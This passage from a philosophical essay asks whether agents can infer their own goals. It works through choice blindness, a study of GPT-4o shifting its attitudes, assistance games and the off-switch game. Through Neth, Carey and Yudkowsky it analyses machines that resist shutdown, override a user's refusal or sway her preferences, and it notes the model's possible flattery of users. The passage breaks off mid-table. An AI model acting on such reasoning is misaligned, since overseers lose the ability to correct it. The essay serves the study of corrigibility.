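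The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead, then asked people why they had chosen it. Many people failed to notice the swap, which Johansson and Hall call choice blindness, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson (2013) tested whether the swaps affected later preferences. People detected no more than a third of them. When they saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it higher. The choice they believed they had made went against any preference they began with, so it can't simply have revealed that preference.

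More than one explanation still fits these findings. A woman who believes she has just picked a certain photograph has evidence, though false, that she prefers it. On Bem's view, she has made a reasonable inference about a preference that has not changed. She is like someone who watches a friend take red balls from an ordinary urn and doesn't know the friend is choosing them on purpose.

Cushman's argument against Bem is that people go on to choose the item more often, as well as rating it more highly. This doesn't seem decisive, because a woman who wrongly believes she prefers Greece will book a holiday there. Telling people about the trick and asking them again would be more informative. Someone who had only drawn a false conclusion would have reason to abandon it, whereas someone who had come to like the face might go on liking it.

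Lee and Daunizeau suggest that most of the change in the ordinary free-choice effect happens during a difficult choice, as people think harder about the options and refine their estimates of what each is worth to them. Psychologists have usually seen the growing gap as a way of reducing dissonance after the choice (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). On Lee and Daunizeau's account, someone torn between two snacks may remember that one always leaves her thirsty. Her new rating would then be more accurate than her old one, and the change would be close to the learning that adaptive utility describes, except that the evidence would come from memory and imagination. But this account can't explain the blind choices, in which people had no options to think about.

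Choosing may also have little effect where people can easily see what an option is worth. *Does choice change preferences?* tested the idea that choices change preferences, using lotteries for real money, and found no support for it. The design made people's initial choices effectively random without deceiving them. A lottery's odds and prizes are stated, so people have less need to consult their past choices than they do when judging a face or a holiday. I think this fits a limited form of the constructive view, in which choices shape preferences mainly where people had weak preferences or none.

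### Writing what one does not believe

Another way to control what people do is to ask everyone to do the same thing. In an "induced compliance" experiment, the experimenter asks people to write an essay arguing for a position they reject, then measures their attitude to that position. The experimenter politely tells some people that the choice is theirs and requires the others to write. In a 1967 experiment that Chen and Risen cite, people who felt free to refuse came to agree with their essays more than people who had no choice. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply as long as everyone agrees to write, because then no one can infer from agreement who held which view.

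Festinger and Bem can both explain why freedom of choice should matter. In Festinger's account, a person who had no choice has an excuse for what she wrote, so she should feel less dissonance. In Bem's, the lack of choice makes her essay poor evidence of what she thinks, just as walks ordered by a doctor are poor evidence that someone likes walking.

In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a much larger test, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. People who wrote against their own opinion moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote on a neutral subject. But those who had been given a sense of choice did not move significantly further than those who had not, which is a problem for both theories. A simpler explanation is that people who have to think of arguments for a position find some of them persuasive, whether or not they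 chose to look for them. If so, the arguments changed their minds, and they did not need to infer anything from having written the essay.

### Essays by a language model

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested induced compliance on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In two preregistered studies, they had the model write a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then measured its attitude towards him. Its attitude moved in the direction of the essay, and the change was much larger when the instructions implied that the model could choose which essay to write.

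Since the researchers chose which kind of essay the model wrote, the difference can't reflect an attitude it already had. Lehr and colleagues describe the result as a functional analogue of human selfhood, meaning that the model behaves in some ways as if it had a self to keep consistent. They say it remains unclear how closely the process resembles attitude change in people.

The resemblance may not go very deep. Writing an essay in a conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The essay affects a later answer because it is part of the text the model responds to. The change should disappear in a new conversation that includes neither the essay nor a stored memory of it, whereas the change in people's ratings of holiday destinations reportedly lasted for years.

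The effect of apparent choice is also closer to the textbook account of dissonance than to what Vaidis and colleagues found in people. The Harvard Gazette notes that introductory psychology courses routinely cover dissonance experiments, so a large language model's training text probably includes many descriptions of how people are supposed to behave in them. The model could reproduce that pattern without the essay having changed any attitude.

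The model may also be responding to the person who asked. Someone who politely requests a favourable essay about Putin gives some evidence of what she would like to read. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on people's judgements of its answers, so its warmer rating of Putin might reflect a guess about her preferences more than any preference of its own.

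## The view that an agent's goal can be set by someone else's preferences

If GPT-4o rated Putin more warmly because it had predicted what its user wanted to read, it was acting on the user's preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that always work this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives three principles for them. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

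Russell's reason is that people can seldom write down everything they care about. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers specify an objective and the machine pursues it. A capable machine with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell thinks people are entitled to pursue their own objectives but machines are not. In 2016 he wrote in Scientific American that a machine of the kind he proposes "has no purpose of its own".

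The mathematical version is called an assistance game, originally cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. In the basic version, the person knows these preferences, while the machine has only a prior over them, which it updates as it watches her. Such games are hard to solve exactly, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system, AssistanceZero, that effectively helped a player in the video game Minecraft when the player could have had any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

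When a person's preferences set an agent's goal, the agent can update its beliefs about that goal because there is a fact about what she prefers. The hypotheses are the utility functions she might have, and her actual preferences make one of them true. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature chooses how much the machine's action is worth before play begins, and the person knows this value but the machine does not. The likelihood comes from a model of how people with given preferences behave, as it did for the observer watching a figure in a maze. The designers have to assume a common scale for the utility functions.

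But the machine is not uncertain about its own basic desire, which is always to satisfy her preferences. It is like a man who wants to give his sister a birthday present she will enjoy and doesn't know whether to buy a book or a scarf. He needs to find out a fact about his sister, though he might say he isn't sure what he wants to buy. His desire to buy the scarf is derived from his desire to give her something she will enjoy, so a Humean can accept that it changes as he learns more about her.

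### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine like this would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman. It assigns probability 0.6 to the booking being worth 10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −20. She knows which is true, and she always decides correctly.

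| | Booking worth 10 (probability 0.6) | Booking worth −20 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The machine should let her decide. If she switches it off, it concludes that the booking would have been bad for her, so stopping does not set back its own goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Under each hypothesis, waiting yields the action's value or zero, whichever is higher, so the result doesn't depend on a common scale. Multiplying her utilities by ten under one hypothesis would change the 6, but waiting would still be best.

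Waiting is worthwhile for the machine only if the person's decision depends on what she wants. If a faulty switch turned the machine off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and disappears if the machine is certain. If it gives probability 0.99 to the booking being worth 10, booking at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

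### When the person may decide wrongly

Say the woman makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

so the machine should still wait unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. But if it is 99% sure that she wants the booking, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

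Sometimes a machine ought to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

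σ² × (average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the machine)

So the machine has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain and her decisions closely match her interests, and less if it is already confident and she is likely to overrule it.

Designers could make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants so that it waits more often. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the machine less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

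In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argues that small errors can remove a machine's incentive to wait for a person's answer. He considers a machine deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. By its estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for her answer is worth 40.5 if she never misleads the machine, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. An answer might be misleading because she lies, she deceives herself, or the machine mishears her.

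The machine may still be willing to listen. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and she says no. The machine should then be about 84% sure that she doesn't want the hotel. But booking would be worth 45 on average if she does want it and −5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 0.16 × 45 + 0.84 × (−5), or about 3. The machine would mostly believe her refusal and book anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting to acquiring free information, which is never a bad idea for a standard expected utility maximiser. Neth's example shows that waiting is different, because it also commits the machine to following her answer.

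Neth adds that some agents would not want the information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule may also have reason to refuse free information. A real machine could reasonably have this doubt, because exact conditioning is so hard to compute.

These objections show that uncertainty about a person's preferences doesn't guarantee that a machine will defer to them. Neth accepts that a machine might still defer most of the time, but he argues that one failure could be irreversible and that people often send misleading signals. He also points out that designers wanted an uncertain goal because they could not specify the right utility function. If deference depends on the prior, they now have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

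Deference is conditional, and it can fail even if the person makes no mistakes in reasoning. *The Oversight Game* reports Garber and colleagues' result that a machine with the right goal may resist shutdown because it has information the person lacks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to agents whatever their goals, but makes an exception for machines that are suitably uncertain about their objective and regard people's interventions as sufficiently rational.

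### Errors in the machine's model

Neth's machine ignores its owner even though its model is reasonable, and a faulty model can have worse results. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine counts the −50 as +54. With this error, the machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing she does will change its choice, including ordering it to shut down.

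The sign error and the −50 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers her utility by 2.5 on average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 to her, she would be better off without the machine. This is consistent with the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the machine's beliefs about her utility are correct. But people mainly need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the machine, and that may include its beliefs.

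Carey shows that a machine built to obey every shutdown order would be worth having. The person could order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeyed, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty machine would, if it could, avoid the situation in which she can give the shutdown order. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a working machine would then shut down too. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that would still work if the rest of the program contained large errors, and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

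A mistaken likelihood can have a similar effect even if the prior includes the truth. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The target could be shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

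Suppose she wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25. It assumes that she chooses her moves as if she were working alone. Someone who wants A would always place her block at the side, while someone who wants B would be equally happy with either position. If she places it at the side, the robot's posterior for A is

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she places her own block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the robot starts with more than 2/3 confidence in B. However rational it thinks she is, she has no move that would get her A.

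In their solution, the robot treats her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B would know that a block at the side might suggest A, so she would place hers on top. If she puts it at the side, the robot can therefore be certain that she wants A, whatever its prior was. This works only in games where people can signal each goal without losing anything. A person who wanted B but put her block at the side without thinking would now get A.

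### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn only by letting the woman decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then choose for itself.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has turned this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. *Updated deference* argues that a machine that defers to someone because she knows more about its goal would do better to learn what she knows and then pursue the goal on its own. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, like the woman with unresolved tastes, and has no further reason to defer.

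Suppose the booking machine could find out what the woman wants by reading her old messages. By its estimate, there is a 0.6 chance that she wants the hotel, worth 10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she would like a rented flat instead, worth 5. Letting her decide is still worth 6, because she would switch off the machine if it proposed the wrong booking. Staying on, reading the messages and booking the right place is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The machine can calculate this in advance, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

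If she wants either the hotel or the flat, this is good for her. But suppose she wants to stay at home and look after her mother, and the machine's prior gives this zero probability. When she reaches for the switch, the machine concludes that she doesn't want the hotel and books the flat.

We can't solve this problem by making the machine believe it has nothing more to learn from her, because it would then learn nothing about its goal from her attempt to switch it off either.

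*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about an extreme case in which a machine is sure that people want the universe filled with office supplies and is uncertain only about the colour. Russell replied that this could happen only if someone had given every other preference a prior of zero. With a broader prior, he said, the machine would be cautious and ask permission before doing anything that might be harmful. He added that if the prior left out the true utility function but included one 0.1% different from it, people would probably still do far better than they could by themselves.

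Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop asking while it is still uncertain, once more information isn't worth the effort of getting it. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would by then be far from what they value. Russell thought that looking for a rule instead of the preferences themselves was still progress, just as writing a method for finding square roots is easier than guessing the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be simpler than a full description of human preferences, but he said that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that people could trust rather than one they could correct.

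Their disagreement is mostly about how good the prior and likelihood will be. If both are good enough, little harm is done when the machine stops deferring, but otherwise it may stop just when people most need to correct it. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty about the goal doesn't protect people against errors in the rule for resolving that uncertainty. Carey's sign error is a simple example of such an error.

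Deference might not require learning. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when its owner asks. The dog would prefer to eat it, but may also prefer to drop it if asked. A machine with a conditional preference like this could stop on request without treating the request as evidence about its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the machine separate utilities for safety and for its task, which *The Oversight Game* describes as ranked, so that success at the task can't outweigh deference. Thorstad thinks that arguments for a catastrophic shutdown problem need further assumptions, and that the technical solutions developed in response greatly reduce performance.

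### Preferences that are unsettled or that the machine changes

So far, the woman has had a definite preference that the machine did not change. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* objects that people don't really have utility functions. Its author had spent the day writing and rewriting the article and cursing the keyboard, but that hardly shows he wanted to spend it that way. A designer has to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake, and two designers could give their machines different rules. The machines might then see all the same behaviour and reach different conclusions, as the two people did about escamoles.

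Russell mentions versions of the assistance game in which people don't know their own preferences. These make sense if a person has a taste to discover. If the donor has no settled preference between the two programmes, the machine could still leave the decision to her, because it is hers to make, but her answer would not be evidence of what she had wanted before. The way the machine asks could also influence her answer, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with bets.

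Changing preferences are easier to handle if the machine has no influence over them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences differ in every round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. Each round therefore has a fact about the person's preferences for the machine to learn.

A real assistant could influence the person's preferences. Suppose the booking machine could raise the chance that she wants the hotel from 0.6 to 0.9 by praising it. If she then decides for herself, the result is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 by her later preferences, compared with 6 without the praise. By her original preferences it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 0, because in three cases out of ten she now accepts a hotel she would have hated. A machine whose goal is to satisfy her later preferences therefore has a reason to persuade her, even though it doesn't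 interfere with the off switch.

Telling the machine to satisfy her original preferences would remove that reason, but it would also make the machine ignore changes of mind it had no part in. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible answers to the question of whether AI systems should satisfy people's past, present or future preferences. It finds that common training methods are closest to objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or for keeping them from changing. Russell lists both the choice among a person's changing preferences and the incentive to alter them as open problems. With more evidence about the woman, the machine could learn what she wanted before the praise and what she wants now, but its designers would still have to decide which of these is its goal.

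## What an agent's own actions can and cannot tell it about its goals

If a machine can learn what a woman wants by watching her, she may be able to learn it by watching herself. Both of them would need a model of how goals lead to actions. For the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues used the softmax formula to work out how likely the moving figure was to take each action, given its goal:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / Σ exp(β × value of each possible action)

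The value of an action is minus the cost of reaching the goal that way. The figure moves at random when β = 0 and takes the better action more reliably as β rises. Baker and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions, and they call the method inverse planning because it reverses this model of planning.

### From a route to a destination

Suppose a woman leaves home half asleep on a Saturday. She is heading for the library or the bakery, with a probability of 0.5 for each, and she can walk round the park or through it. Going round saves a minute on the way to the library and wastes two minutes on the way to the bakery. If each minute costs 1 and β is 1, then

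P(round | library) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73

P(round | bakery) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12

She goes round, so the posterior for the library is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

People judge others in much the same way. When a figure in a maze walked around a wall, people thought the figure was less likely to be heading for a particular goal if the wall had a gap that would have been a shortcut to that goal.

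The prior matters too, since a complicated enough goal will fit any route. Someone who pauses at a corner on her way home may have wanted to pause there. Baker and colleagues give each more complicated goal a lower prior, which repeated detours to the same place can overcome, especially if they begin from different starting points.

The woman can do this calculation about herself once she is fully awake, halfway round the park. But it works only because her goal influenced her route before she knew what the goal was. If she had instead stood at her front door wondering where she wanted to go, she might have given the library a probability of 0.7 and worked out that going round would save her 0.1 minutes on average. She would have reached that answer whichever place she wanted to go, so her route is equally likely on both hypotheses and her probability stays at 0.7.

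The more carefully an agent acts on its estimate of its goals, the less its actions can add to that estimate. Habits, impulses and slips are better evidence. An agent that chooses to go to the library can still learn from how it feels when it gets there, as in adaptive utility, but that evidence comes from the outcome, not the choice.

### The same action from different beliefs

The figures in the mazes could see everything, so Baker and colleagues assumed that the figures' beliefs matched the facts and left inferring beliefs and goals together for later work. Outside a maze, an action usually depends on both the agent's beliefs and its goals.

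Say the woman takes an umbrella to work. She might think there is a 0.2 chance of rain and that getting wet would be a loss of 10, or a 0.5 chance of rain and a loss of 4. Either way the umbrella saves her 2 on average, and she will carry it if the nuisance is less than 2. By offering her umbrellas of every weight, we could discover that carrying one is worth 2 to her, but not how likely she thinks rain is or how much she minds getting wet.

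A forecast might distinguish the two cases. If it is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, a 0.2 probability of rain rises to 0.43 and a 0.5 probability rises to 0.75. She should then put up with a nuisance of up to 4.3 in the first case and up to 3 in the second. But this assumes that carrying an umbrella is equally annoying in all weathers. If it is more annoying on a dry day, the two cases can match again.

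They can in fact match completely. Let P(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, such as rain, and let u(x, s) be the utility of outcome x in that state. Take any other probabilities Q(s) that give zero only where P does, and define new utilities

v(x, s) = u(x, s) × P(s) / Q(s)

Then Q(s) × v(x, s) = P(s) × u(x, s) in every state, so every option has the same expected utility under both descriptions. In the example, P gives rain a probability of 0.2 and Q gives it 0.5. Utilities in the rain are therefore multiplied by 0.4, which turns the loss of 10 into a loss of 4, and utilities on a dry day are multiplied by 1.6. Forecasts no longer help to tell the two descriptions apart, because both still rank the options the same way after conditioning on a forecast.

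Economists such as Edi Karni have studied this problem under the name of state-dependent utility. Offering the woman bets does not solve it, because a bet that pays a pound if it rains is worth 0.2 to her on either description (0.2 × 1 on the first and 0.5 × 0.4 on the second). The usual solution is to assume that a pound is worth the same to her whatever the weather. Her choices can show that she always prefers more money to less, but they cannot show that an extra pound is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun.

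With an assumption like this, choices can in theory reveal beliefs and desires separately, though perhaps poorly. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) analysed softmax choices between options with uncertain results. The choices gave a good estimate of how consistently the agent maximised expected utility, but hardly separated its beliefs from its utilities. Including choices with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable with unlimited data, but with a realistic number of choices it narrowed the range of estimates by less than 1%. These figures depend on the prior and the design of the study, but they suggest that an agent could have a long record of its decisions and still not know whether it avoided a risk because it thought a bad outcome was likely or because it strongly disliked that outcome.

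*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that behaviour only partially identifies an agent's world model, which includes both its picture of how things work and what it finds rewarding.

### Mistakes that are not random

Softmax agents make random mistakes, whereas people often make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman mention a person who smokes every day and regrets it. They model one source of such behaviour by dividing the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, $80 in eight days is worth 8.9 now and $70 in seven days is worth 8.75, so someone prefers to wait for the $80. A week later, the $80 is worth 40 and the $70 is worth 70, so she takes the $70.

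Evans and colleagues infer beliefs, preferences and biases together. One of their examples involves a man called Bob in a neighbourhood with doughnut shops and a vegetarian salad bar. Suppose Bob goes into a doughnut shop. The probability of this is 0.9 if he prefers doughnuts. If he prefers salad, it is 0.1, or 0.8 if he is also prone to temptation. With even prior odds on doughnuts or salad, an observer who ignores temptation becomes 90% sure that Bob prefers doughnuts. If the observer thinks a salad lover is equally likely to be prone to temptation or not, the chance that a salad lover goes in is 0.45, and the posterior for doughnuts is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45) = 0.67.

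Other behaviour can help. Someone who foresees the temptation will avoid the doughnut shop if she can, so a long detour round it would be good evidence that she doesn't want to eat there. But this inference works only because the model allows a few specific kinds of mistake.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

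Any reward function at all can fit. For whatever goal we like to name, there is a planner that ignores goals and produces exactly what the person does. Several pairs fit in an almost trivial way:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Always takes the best action |
| To avoid doing what she does at each moment | Always takes the worst action |
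| Nothing | Follows fixed routines |
| The opposite of what we would ordinarily say | Gets the opposite of what she wants as reliably as we would say she gets what she wants |

In the park example, making β negative has this kind of effect. If β is −1, the woman tends to take the longer way, and her walk round the park lowers the probability of the library to 0.23 instead of raising it to 0.86.

To update her prior over goals, she needs the likelihood, which is the probability of her behaviour given each goal. That probability is an average over the planners she might have, and nobody can calculate it without a prior over planners. Watching her in more situations does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. She might be 99% sure that she is a sensible person who likes her life, and give the other 1% to being a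 perverse person who hates it and always picks what she hates. Both hypotheses predict the same actions, so she will stay 99% sure however many of her actions she observes.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Here each explanation is a pair: what a person wants and how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour is enough to generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines of code to add "she wants to do whatever she does" or "she follows fixed routines", so these pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Changing the sign of both what she wants and how she chooses also takes very little code, so we cannot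 use simplicity to distinguish a reasonable account from its exact opposite.

It is less certain that a reasonable account is more complicated than the trivial ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. A reasonable account has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, seeing irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational. This makes the conjecture plausible. The proofs about the trivial pairs don't rely on it, but they do assume a reasonable programming language, because in a strange enough language any account could be written as a single character.

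People still often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone could not have supplied them. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt that a thirsty man wants water. It is more of a problem in the case of a smoker, who may want to smoke and feel obliged to regret it, or may want to stop and be too weak to do it, because reasonable people would choose different priors.

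Most practical methods assume some imperfect model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) think no such model will ever be completely accurate, so in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they work out exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about goals, and better models reduced them. An agent's theory of its own weaknesses therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but a seriously wrong one could mislead it about what it wants.

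### What behaviour reveals about a rational agent

Even with a correct model of how an agent chooses, we may be unable to infer its goals from its behaviour. Suppose a walker values a reward one step away at 0.9 of an immediate one. She might get 4.5 whenever she reaches a certain bench and lose 5 when she leaves it on the next step. When she arrives, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel and she takes the same routes as someone who gets nothing from the bench. Computer scientists call this kind of change to the rewards potential shaping. We can't tell from her route whether she enjoys reaching the bench and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about it at all.

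Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what various kinds of evidence leave open even when there is an unlimited amount of it. Apart from rewards for things that could never happen, the main cases are these:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
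| Softmax choices of action with a known β | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Softmax comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour, with a known β | Nothing |
| Comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards |
| Preferences among lotteries over complete histories | The scale, and some potential shaping |

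Choices reveal more about preferences when the chooser sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who never makes a mistake always chooses the better option, however small its advantage. A softmax chooser who picks one option 73% of the time must value it 1/β more than the other, so how often she makes mistakes shows how strong her preference is.

But β has to be known, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, find the same ambiguity in competitive games and remove it by fixing the overall size of the rewards by convention. That is enough to predict what players will do, but not to tell whether an agent cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, adds that if a model leaves out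 something relevant, the rewards it learns can reflect the traveller's beliefs or constraints. A commuter who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed may look like someone who dislikes it.

How rewards are divided among an action's results matters when circumstances change. Suppose an agent often presses a button that leads to heads or tails with equal probability, and its choices show that pressing is worth 5 on average. Heads could be worth 10 and tails 0, or heads −90 and tails 100. If heads becomes 90% likely, pressing is worth 9 with the first pair of rewards and −71 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards can depend on results, a reward function that perfectly fits an agent's behaviour in one environment may imply almost anything about what the agent should do wherever a new environment works differently.

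Observing an agent in several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, so an agent that wants to understand its own goals would learn much more by trying varied circumstances than by repeating a familiar routine.

Later work has mostly extended these limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that in a fixed environment an expert's behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of situations and actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks rewards that would lead to approximately the same strategic behaviour, rather than a player's exact rewards. Even this weaker aim can fail if the players only use one pair of strategies.

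For many purposes the ambiguity is harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. This improvement didn't depend on whether people took the coast road for the view or for some other reason that produces the same trips. An agent trying to learn which things it wants for their own sake does need to distinguish between such reasons.

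### Looking at one's own reasoning

An agent may know how it reached a decision as well as what it decided. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Her hand is strong enough to beat almost anything he could hold, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has judged from his confidence that he will.

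In this hand the two possible goals are exact opposites, and each comes with a belief that makes calling sensible, so Alice can't tell from her call alone which goal and belief she had. If she could read her own algorithm, she could see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were above or below a half. She would then know both what she believed and what she wanted.

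The agent would have to know what the parts of her algorithm stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" might not represent her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain have no names.

Some agents may also have no separate beliefs and desires to find. In Q-learning, a common method of training artificial agents that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent stores a number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after seeing what happens. It need not store how likely each result is or how good each result would be. An agent that learned to carry an umbrella this way could search its whole memory and find only a number for how good it is to carry one. The rewards it received in training might explain that number, but they are not part of how it now decides.

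People are usually in a better position than this. The woman with the umbrella can ask herself how likely she thinks rain is, and if she answers "about one in five", a loss of 10 fits her behaviour better than a loss of 4. Her answer is fallible, but it gives her evidence she could not get from the fact that she took the umbrella. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

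Introspection helps less in deciding what counts as a mistake. If the smoker notices both a craving and the thought that he ought to stop, he still has to decide which reflects what he wants. The man who ate escamoles had to make a similar decision about his disgust. Introspection can help an agent choose between rival accounts of its goals when they differ about the steps that led to an action. If they agree about every step and differ only about which steps were errors, the agent needs a normative assumption, just as an outside observer does.

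### Comparing what is at stake under each goal

Suppose an agent has learned all it can and still gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals. The goals rank x and y in opposite orders, and the two options have equal expected utility. As with durian and mango, multiplying the utilities under one goal by, say, 3 would break the tie without changing the preferences those utilities represent.

More choices would not reveal the right multiplier. Skalse and colleagues show that even a complete set of preferences among lotteries does not determine the scale. The agent's error rate could reveal it only if β were known to be the same under both goals.

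Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have the same problem when someone divides her confidence between moral theories, and they have proposed several ways to set a common scale. Suppose an agent has four options and thinks these two goals equally likely:

| Option | Utility under the first goal | Utility under the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 10 |
| v | 0 | 5 |
| w | 0 | 5 |

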